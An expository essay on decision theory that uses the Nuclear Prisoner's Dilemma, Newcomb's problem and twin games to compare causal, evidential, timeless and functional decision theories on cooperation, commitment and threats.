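# Timeless Decision Theory and the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma: Cooperation, Threats and Fair Division among Agents Who Predict Each Other

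## The Prisoner's Dilemma, its nuclear version and the standard theories of choice

The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard two-player example in game theory. In the ordinary game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The third move, Nuke, is disastrous for both players if either chooses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, devised the nuclear version. It raises the question of whether an agent can be open to deals without also being open to blackmail. This question matters most for timeless decision theory and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop. Both recommend cooperating in some single plays of the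 Prisoner's Dilemma where causal decision theory recommends defecting.

Deals and threats have a common form, which makes the question difficult. A player who proposes a deal plans to cooperate if the other player cooperates and to defect otherwise. A player who makes a threat plans to defect if the other player cooperates and to press Nuke otherwise. An agent who adjusts her move to such plans can gain from the deal but lose from the threat. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent should respond to offers that benefit both sides but not to threats.

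These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Nuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (−100, −100) |
| **Defect** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (−100, −100) |
| **Nuke** | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) |

Two players who both defect get 1 each. If they make a deal to cooperate instead, each gets 3. If one successfully threatens the other, the threatener gets 5 and the victim gets 0.

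The four cells without Nuke come from a model of blackmail that Stuart Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. Armstrong set the payoff for Nuke at minus infinity. The figure of −100 comes from a later statement by Yudkowsky, which a LessWrong user quotes in *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* (2025). The difference matters when a player is unsure whether a threat is real. Suppose that a player who defects will meet Nuke with probability p and Defect otherwise. Defecting is then worth 1 − 101p on average, while cooperating with a defector is worth 0, so defecting is better on average if p is below 1 in 101. With a payoff of minus infinity, any chance of Nuke would outweigh all the other payoffs.

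### Dominance, equilibrium and the Pareto frontier

The ordinary game is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of a prosecutor who separates two prisoners and invites each to confess. Any four payoffs produce the dilemma if a lone defector gets the most, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and a lone cooperator. Here the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, in that order.

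One move strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the ordinary game Defect strictly dominates Cooperate, because it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player can work this out from her own payoffs alone, without assuming anything about how the other player thinks. In the nuclear game Defect dominates Cooperate only weakly, because both yield −100 against Nuke. Weak dominance means that a move never does worse than another and sometimes does better. Cooperate and Defect both weakly dominate Nuke, which yields −100 whatever the other player does.

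A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing her own move while the other's stays the same. In the ordinary game, the only one is (Defect, Defect). It is still an equilibrium in the nuclear game, and a strict one, since a player who alone switches to another move falls from 1 to 0 or −100. But (Nuke, Nuke) is now an equilibrium too, because if one player is going to press Nuke, the other's move makes no difference. There are no other equilibria, even if the players may choose at random. Defect is the only best reply whenever there is some chance that the other player will not press Nuke, so Nuke is a best reply only when the other player is certain to press it.

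No player has a reason to press Nuke for its own sake. If a player sees that her threat to press it has failed and the other player has defected, carrying out the threat would leave her 101 points worse off than defecting as well, which would get her 1 point.

The effect of adding a third move depends on its payoff. Philosophers and political scientists have studied an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the third move lets either player call the game off and gives both a payoff somewhere between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In that game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Defect no longer dominates and (Defect, Defect) is no longer an equilibrium, because a player who expects defection would rather opt out. Opting out protects a player against exploitation, but Nuke does not, since it leaves its user far worse off than exploitation would.

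The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which no player can gain without another losing. On this table it contains (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). Mutual defection lies below it, because both players prefer (3, 3), and every outcome with Nuke lies below all the rest. If the players may also agree on lotteries, the frontier includes the straight lines from (0, 5) to (3, 3) and from (3, 3) to (5, 0). Mutual cooperation is still on the frontier, because tossing a coin to decide who defects alone would give each player an average of 2.5, which is less than 3. The dilemma is that the game's only strict equilibrium, mutual defection, lies off the frontier. Because the frontier also includes outcomes as lopsided as (5, 0), avoiding waste does not by itself settle who should get what.

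### One play, with everything in the payoffs

People new to the Prisoner's Dilemma often say that defecting will hurt the defector later, which is correct if the game is repeated. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, described a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting, and noted that it is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end. With the payoffs above, defecting against such a player gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in every later round, so it brings no expected net gain if the chance of a further round is always at least one half.

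In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the players meet once, and nothing either does will bring a later reward or punishment. Yudkowsky's statement of the game allows players to have track records, which may still matter as evidence of what they will do. The assumption excludes only future benefits from a player's present move, such as a reputation for ruthlessness that frightens her next opponent. Any such benefit would belong in the payoffs, and including it would change the game.

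*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that the usual story of two prisoners misleads people because hardly anyone can pretend to have no concern at all for the other prisoner. It replaces the prisoners with humanity and a machine that values only paperclips. Both need the same substance, which for humanity is the cure for a disease that is killing billions, and they will deal with each other only once. Most readers really do prefer the outcome in which humanity defects and the machine cooperates, and the logic of the dilemma is otherwise unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that the payoffs should already include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate, and that teachers of game theory tell their students this, mostly without success.

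A simple calculation supports Hanson's point. Suppose the numbers in the table were dollars, and each player valued the other's dollars as much as her own. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 to each player, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Each player would do better by cooperating whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma. The payoffs in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma therefore already include any sympathy the players feel for each other, and that sympathy cannot be counted again as a reason to cooperate.

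### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

A player may still be able to infer something about the other's choice from her own. Decision theorists usually study this possibility through a single-agent puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Nozick (1969) brought to philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it guessed that she would take only that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time. The dollar amounts stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

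| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about which outcome will occur. It weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, and recommends the act with the highest expected value. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is good evidence that the million is missing, so its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

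Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences, weighting each outcome by how probable it would be if the agent performed the act. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let q be the probability that the box is full. Taking only that box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves the box empty.

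The argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is unusual and happens to reward irrationality. Medical examples also support their view. Suppose a condition causes both an illness and a harmless, enjoyable habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not prevent the illness, and it seems foolish to give up a pleasure just for good news. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the medical cases but still take one box in Newcomb's problem. They think that saying the problem rewards irrationality assumes the point in dispute. That seems right, but they still need to explain how a predictor differs from a disease.

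*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes two separated prisoners. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each prisoner also faces Newcomb's choice, with the partner's decision in place of the prediction. Nobody has to make a forecast, because a simulation of the agent could serve as the predictor, and another person in the same position is a rough simulation. The simulation can be very rough, since with these payoffs EDT and CDT recommend different choices as soon as the agent thinks her partner's choice will match hers with a probability above 0.5005. Some later philosophers, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that the two puzzles differ in important ways.

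The threshold is higher with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the other player makes the same choice as her with probability m, whether she cooperates or defects, a follower of EDT values cooperation at 3m and defection at 5 − 4m, so she cooperates if m is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. A follower of CDT defects at every value of m. Lewis agreed with CDT that it is rational to defect, however alike the two prisoners are and however sure they are that they will choose alike. With the Nuke column added, a follower of CDT who treats the other player's move as beyond her influence still defects unless she is certain that the other player will choose Nuke, in which case all her moves are equally bad.

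### Commitment

A commitment is a step that an agent takes in advance to fix what she will do later. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would sign a binding contract to take only one box if she were offered it before the prediction, because signing would cause the predictor to expect one box and put in the million. She would refuse the same contract after the prediction. Some defenders of CDT therefore grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but maintain that the act itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who follows their theory needs no contract, because she will act as she would have wished to bind herself to act.

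In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a plain promise to cooperate does not help the player who makes it, even if she cannot break it, because the other player then gets 5 by defecting. She needs a conditional commitment, and the other player has to know of it. Yudkowsky's statement describes two ways this could happen. The players might have a record of doing what they say, or they might be computer programs that can read each other's code, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). If one player has visibly bound herself to cooperate if the other does and defect otherwise, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates out of self-interest.

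When Nuke is added as an option, a player with the same power to bind herself can use it to make a threat. She commits to defect if the other player cooperates and to press Nuke otherwise. The other player then gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else.

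## How timeless and functional decision theory reason about a twin

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma even when she is certain that the other player will make the same choice. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), recommend cooperating in that case. The usual example is the Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent and her twin reason the same way from the same considerations, and both know this. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, so neither can causally affect what the other does. These are the agent's payoffs in the version Yudkowsky and Soares use. The twin's payoffs mirror them, and dollars again stand for how much each player values an outcome.

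| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT starts from some probability q that her twin will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way and defects too, and each gets $1,000.

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. If she cooperates, her twin has almost certainly cooperated too, so she can expect $1,000,000. She cooperates because she can expect only $1,000 if she defects.

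A follower of FDT also cooperates. She and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning, so she sees herself as deciding how it concludes for both of them, rather than treating her act as evidence of what her twin will do. She gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so she cooperates. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact twin, she compares three outcomes, worth 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and −100 if both press Nuke, and again cooperates.

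### A node for a computation

TDT came first and grew out of a problem with causal networks, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose neither of two variables affects the other, and someone already knows everything that causes either of them. By the standard rules for such networks, she should then learn nothing more about one variable from the value of the other.

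*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a case that breaks this rule. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of one half. The rule implies that she should give a probability of one quarter to the Mongolian calculator showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. A bet that paid $100 in that event would then be worth $25 to her. But she would not pay ten cents for it, because she knows that the two displays will match.

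If the displays matched because someone had sent the same number to both places in sealed envelopes, the observer could open an envelope and remove her uncertainty. With the calculators, she has nothing physical left to inspect and is missing the result of the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for that result to the network, with an arrow to each display. When the Mongolian display lights up, the observer can infer the node's value and from that the number on Neptune. The node represents what she does not know, and it belongs in the network because her uncertainty about arithmetic follows the same rules as her uncertainty about causes. Yudkowsky does not claim that the number physically acts on the displays.

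TDT then treats the agent the same way. Her network contains a node for the output of the abstract computation she carries out when she decides. Arrows run from this node to her own act, to the act of any twin who carries out the same computation, and to the forecast of anyone who has an accurate model of her. Further arrows run from these acts and forecasts to the payoffs. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a forum post, gave an early summary of the theory as the instruction to choose as though you controlled the output of this computation everywhere that anyone runs or simulates it.

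Yudkowsky uses "computation" to mean a procedure together with its inputs. For example, 678 × 987 is a computation because it has only one possible output, while "multiply by three" is not, because its output depends on the number being multiplied. The agent's computation likewise includes her beliefs, aims and situation, so two people who use the same general method of deciding may be carrying out different computations.

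Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two calculators subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems whose behaviour comes from computing the same function both depend subjunctively on that function. In their example, if one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too. The calculators need not share a causal history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently.

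Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are independent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

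### The three formulas

All three theories recommend the act with the highest expected utility. They differ in what the agent supposes when she works out what an act would lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares express the difference in three formulas, given here with F as shorthand for one long variable name:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

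FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F = a))

The letter a stands for any available action, and "argmaxₐ" picks the action that maximizes the expression after it. V is the utility of the outcome, P is the agent's set of probabilities, and E is the average value of V under those probabilities. The vertical bar means "given". Obs is the variable for what the agent observes, x is what she has actually observed, and Act is her physical act. EDT needs only these terms. The agent adds the supposition "I do a" to what she knows, as if she had learned it, and works out how well off she would expect to be.

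The other two formulas also need G, a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable Act to a, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. She ignores whatever would have led her to do a. If the graph has an arrow from the twins' shared way of thinking to each twin's act, the operation cuts the arrow into her own act. Her twin's act is not downstream of hers, so the probability q stays the same, and she calculates that defecting earns her $1,000 more.

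In the formula for FDT, G contains mathematical and logical connections as well as causal ones, and the agent intervenes on F instead of Act. F is the variable in her model for the output of FDT itself when it runs on the inputs P, G and x. Her act and her twin's both depend on F, so setting F to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and gives her $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gives her $1,000. The formula refers to its own output, but this does not cause an endless regress, because the agent needs only a name for F and does not have to know its value in advance. She supposes each possible value in turn and then outputs the best one.

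A follower of FDT still cooperates once this reasoning has made her nearly sure that she and her twin will both cooperate, even though she could then apparently defect and collect $1,001,000. The explanation follows Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to a similar objection about Newcomb's problem. To find out what would happen if she defected, she has to suppose that her decision function has a different output, and on that supposition her twin acts differently too. Second thoughts are part of the reasoning that the twins share, so if they lead her to defect, they lead her twin to defect too.

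The two graphs therefore lead to different conclusions about what would have happened. If a follower of CDT is asked afterwards whether she regrets defecting, she will say that cooperating would have left her with nothing. She is imagining that she cooperates and her exact twin does not, although she never believed that this could happen.

Unlike CDT's formula, FDT's does not include the condition Obs = x, because x is already an input to the function that F stands for. An agent who observes something else intervenes on a different variable. This makes no difference to the twins, who observe nothing before they choose, but it matters a great deal once an agent has received a threat. The three theories agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act is an effect of that act, as in most everyday choices.

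FDT's main technical weakness is that it can require an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a function outputs "cooperate" on a certain input, that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. No one has a satisfactory account of what would follow from an impossible supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They considered having the agent suppose instead that she used a different function, which is at least possible. But a predictor who has studied her real function would still be predicting that one, unless she also supposes that his forecasts change to match, which brings back the original difficulty. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow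 questions about who is predicting her.

FDT's formula also takes the graph as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has a comparable method for the non-causal arrows that FDT needs. This matters little in the twin case, because the story stipulates that the two reason alike. For real pairs of agents, someone has to judge, without guidance from the formula, whether they are computing the same function.

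### Newcomb's problem with a twin in place of the predictor

The payoff table for the twins has the same four numbers in the same places as the table for Newcomb's problem. Lewis pointed out this equivalence, in which defecting corresponds to taking both boxes and the twin's act corresponds to the prediction. The argument for either answer depends only on the agent having no causal influence over the million and on her choice being good evidence about it, so it doesn't matter that the prediction in Newcomb's problem comes before the choice.

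Yudkowsky and Soares accept the equivalence and explain it with a single graph. A reliable predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, which is in effect a twin of her. The graph therefore has one arrow from F to the agent's act and another from F to the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, though by different reasoning: $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

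Because the two problems are equivalent, a consistent person must either take both boxes and defect or take one box and cooperate. Lewis favoured taking both boxes, and therefore defecting. Someone who believes it is sensible to cooperate with their exact copy can instead conclude that they should take one box.

### The smoking lesion

So far FDT and EDT have recommended the same actions. The smoking lesion, a numerical version of the kind of medical case that supports CDT, is traditionally used to distinguish them. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal lung cancer 99 per cent of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

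If everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Abstaining is worth $990,000, because it would be excellent evidence that the agent is healthy, and smoking is worth $11,000. So EDT recommends abstaining, while CDT and FDT recommend smoking. FDT's graph has an arrow from F to the agent's act but none from F to the cancer, because the lesion does not depend on any computation of her decision. Her chance of having the lesion is therefore the same whichever output of F she supposes.

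Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ, although many philosophers have treated them as the same problem and concluded that anyone who takes one box should also abstain from smoking. If a follower of CDT could bind herself in advance, she would commit to taking one box, because this causes the predictor to fill it, but not to abstaining, because this has no effect on the lesion. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to her decisions, even though CDT recommends the dominant act in both at the moment of choice.

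Defenders of EDT answer the smoking example with the tickle defence, which comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. The lesion affects what people do by affecting what they want, and an agent can usually notice a craving. She can already infer from the craving that she probably has the lesion. Once she has taken this into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends that she smoke. But versions of EDT that use this defence also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. By Lewis's equivalence, they should then recommend defecting against a twin.

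Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of Eells's argument. The example works against EDT only if the agent doesn't know her own desires, which is unrealistic. It also gives her false information, because if she lives among followers of EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking and the lesion cannot be correlated among people like her. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example, and they base their case on another, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015.

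A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if and only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter explains all this. A follower of EDT who receives it pays. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she has them, so she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

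But paying does nothing about termites. Let p be the probability that she has them. A homeowner who would refuse to pay loses $1,000,000 × p on average. One who would pay loses that amount plus $1,000 × (1 − p), because she receives the letter and pays whenever her house is free of termites. A follower of EDT loses this extra money even if she knows her own desires perfectly. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. This case is better evidence against EDT than the smoking lesion. It also matters for dealings between agents, because anyone who can predict a follower of EDT can extract money from her by arranging for her to receive good news.

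### Would a follower of CDT choose to change?

Yudkowsky also argues that followers of CDT would choose to become more like followers of TDT. Suppose an agent can rewrite her own decision method, as a computer program might, and expects to face Newcomb's problem next week. CDT recommends that she rewrite it to take one box, for the same reason that it recommends signing a contract to take one box before the prediction is made. Yudkowsky calls a theory reflectively inconsistent if its followers wish they used a different one.

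EDT has the same trouble in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Participants in a trial drink one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When the ice cream arrives, a follower of EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, she would have committed herself to eating vanilla. A commitment at that point is no evidence about which soda she will get, so chocolate is worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000.

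Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a limit to the argument about CDT. Like the contract, the rewrite cannot affect a prediction already made. A follower of CDT would therefore change how she responds to future predictions but still take both boxes whenever the prediction came before the change.

The same limit applies to twins. Suppose someone will copy the agent tomorrow and have her play against the copy. If she rewrites herself today to cooperate with the copy, the copy will have the new rule too, and she will get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If someone copied her yesterday, the rewrite changes only her own move and costs her $1,000 whatever the copy does. By her own standards, the best rule is therefore to cooperate with copies made after the rewrite and defect against those made before it, whereas a follower of TDT would cooperate with both.

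Some causal decision theorists accept this result and hold that it can be rational to use one method today while wanting a different one for tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory that advises people to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Their argument counts against building CDT into a machine that can modify itself, but it gives a follower of CDT who already faces her twin no reason to cooperate.

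The argument also has to exclude some problems, because someone can design a problem to make any theory fail this test. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. Any sensible agent would rewrite herself to do so, but that does not make alphabetical order a good way to decide. He therefore limits the test to what he calls decision-determined problems, in which what happens to an agent depends on which choice she makes, or is the kind of agent to make, and not on how she arrives at it.

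TDT may fail outside this class. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposed a tournament in which each entrant submits a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against TDT programs. Mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Each TDT program is equally likely to meet the entrant's program or another TDT program. The TDT programs know what the entrant submitted but not which opponent they are playing. If the entrant submits a CDT program, they still cooperate, because cooperating brings them 2.5 on average and defecting brings them 1. The CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. An entrant who follows TDT would therefore prefer to submit a program that does not. Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class for which he had claimed consistency, because the other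 programs respond to how the entrant's decision depends on theirs, not just to the decision itself. The reply is fair, but agents who reason about each other often play games of this kind.

### Being rich and being rational

The other main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. In the twin game, two followers of FDT get $1,000,000 each, and two followers of CDT get $1,000 each. When people make the same point about Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper did in an early 1978 account of CDT.

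James Joyce developed this answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the extra thousand and Irene leaves it. When Irene asks why she is not rich, Rachel replies that the psychologist who made the prediction knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did, and she got it. She admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type, but Joyce writes that in wishing to be that type she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". By the time they chose, Rachel could get either nothing or $1,000, while Irene could get either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000.

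Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair. If a mind reader gave a million dollars to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else, the poverty of the others would show nothing about how well they decide. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she forecasts an agent will do, however the agent decides, so someone who takes one box out of habit, or because it comes first in the alphabet, also gets the million. Rachel's options were poor only because she was going to take the thousand, whereas a person with the lesion is worse off whether she smokes or abstains.

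Joyce's Rachel could accept all of this and still defend herself by saying that although her disposition gave her poor options, it had stopped affecting the boxes by the time she chose. In Yudkowsky's terms, she would count a problem as fair only if it rewards acts that an agent has already performed, and he shows that no theory does better than CDT on such problems. The dispute is therefore about how to judge a choice. Joyce judges it by the difference it makes to a situation already in place, whereas FDT's standard is how things go for an agent whose reasoning leads to that choice, including the effects of other people having predicted it.

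Dominance does not settle whether to cooperate with a twin. Defecting dominates cooperating if the twin's act stays the same when the agent's changes, but a follower of FDT rejects this comparison. If the two acts change together, cooperating is better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, and they prefer to compare theories by how much utility their followers get. A follower of CDT can object that this standard is not neutral either, because it compares agents who faced different boxes or partners.

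Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, more generally, that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem. They have not proved this, and they have no exact definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This seems fair because the punishment depends only on how people act, but that FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison would require each agent to act differently from a copy of herself, but they do not know how to turn this into a general rule. Their evidence for the claim is a list of examples and their failure to find an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

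### From TDT to FDT

These ideas first took shape on the forum LessWrong. By the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky had mentioned his timeless theory there but had not published it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) was an attempt by another contributor, Wei Dai, to assemble a theory from the ideas under discussion. Yudkowsky posted his summary of TDT as a follow-up that August and published the long paper in 2010.

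Dai describes the agent as a program, S, that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input, X, and produces an output. To choose the output, the agent works out what each possible output would lead to in every program that runs S on X, or that runs another routine that always gives the same result. The physical universe counts as one such program, with S embedded in it. This is close to TDT, but Dai's agent does not first use X to update the probabilities of the different ways the world might be, which is why his proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

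In one of his examples, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $10,000, provided he predicts she would have handed over the $100 after heads. The agent begins with $100. If she would pay, she ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If she would refuse, she ends with $100 either way. Someone who has seen the coin land heads, and now considers only worlds in which it did, expects only to lose $100 by paying. Dai's agent still weighs both results of the toss, so she pays.

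In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theory had open problems, and that Dai and another contributor, Nesov, might have solved one of them. FDT, which followed in 2017, combines TDT with Dai's updateless decision theory. It keeps TDT's graph and its intervention on the output of a computation. As in Dai's theory, the agent still considers possibilities that her observations have ruled out. The three theories make up the family of logical decision theories.

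The formula for FDT given above selects an act for the observation that the agent has made. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent selects a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. They leave this version out of their formulas for simplicity, because as far as they can tell the two versions differ only in problems with more than one agent. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma is such a problem.

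## When one agent's choice depends on another's

Unlike exact twins, most players have at best a rough copy or an imperfect model of each other, so a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) has to ask how far the other player's move depends on her own reasoning. Let p be the probability that his move matches hers because it depends on the same computation, and suppose that he otherwise makes the opposite move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she should cooperate if p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The arithmetic is the same for a follower of evidential decision theory who expects a matching move with probability p.

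The payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the twins lower the threshold to 50.05 per cent, as in Newcomb's problem. The extra money from defecting is a thousandth of what the other player's cooperation is worth, so even a slight dependence between their choices is enough to favour cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at 75 per cent. They think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same move 90 per cent of the time, because the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

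An opponent's move will usually depend partly on the agent's reasoning and partly on things unrelated to her, so he is unlikely to do the opposite every time he fails to match her. Let c be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and d the probability that he cooperates if she defects. On the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, cooperating is worth 3c to her and defecting is worth 1 + 4d. If he shares her computation with probability p and otherwise always defects, then c is p and d is 0, so she should cooperate if p is above one third. If he otherwise always cooperates, then c is 1 and d is 1 − p, so p has to be above one half. If d is at least one half, she never gains by cooperating, even when c is 1.

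Adding Nuke doesn't change these comparisons if the other player is equally likely to press it whatever she does. But if defecting makes him more likely to press it, each percentage point of added probability lowers her expected payoff by about one point, which is half the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Suppose the other player is a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it. Both c and d are 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5, and FDT recommends defecting. It also recommends defecting against a person who cooperates with everyone out of kindness, because that person's move doesn't depend on the other player's either. Followers of FDT cooperate when the other player's move depends on theirs in a way that makes cooperating more profitable, not because they like cooperation or wish to reward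 it.

Two players can also act alike without either move depending on the other. If 95 per cent of the people in a town cooperate out of habit, a visitor who cooperates will match 95 per cent of them. But they would cooperate just as often if she defected, so defecting is worth 4.8 to her and cooperating only 2.85.

Shared values do not create the dependence either. Two selfish players have the same kind of aim but may reason quite differently. Any concern players have for each other is already included in the payoffs.

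Even when two agents follow the same theory, one's choice may not depend on the other's, because a computation includes its inputs. Suppose an agent's twin cooperates without any information about her move, and she sees this before choosing. She now has an input that he lacked, so FDT recommends that she defect, unless he chose by working out what she would do on seeing his move.

A similar problem arises when a player only guesses whether others are trustworthy. He might cooperate with anyone who seems sincere, and usually be right because most people are. But if a cheat would seem just as sincere to him, his move does not depend on whether the other player will cheat, so she gains by cheating. An agent who could profit from a deal therefore has a reason to make her reasoning easy to check. If the other player cannot tell whether her reasoning is trustworthy or only looks that way, she has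 a stronger reason to make it look trustworthy and then defect.

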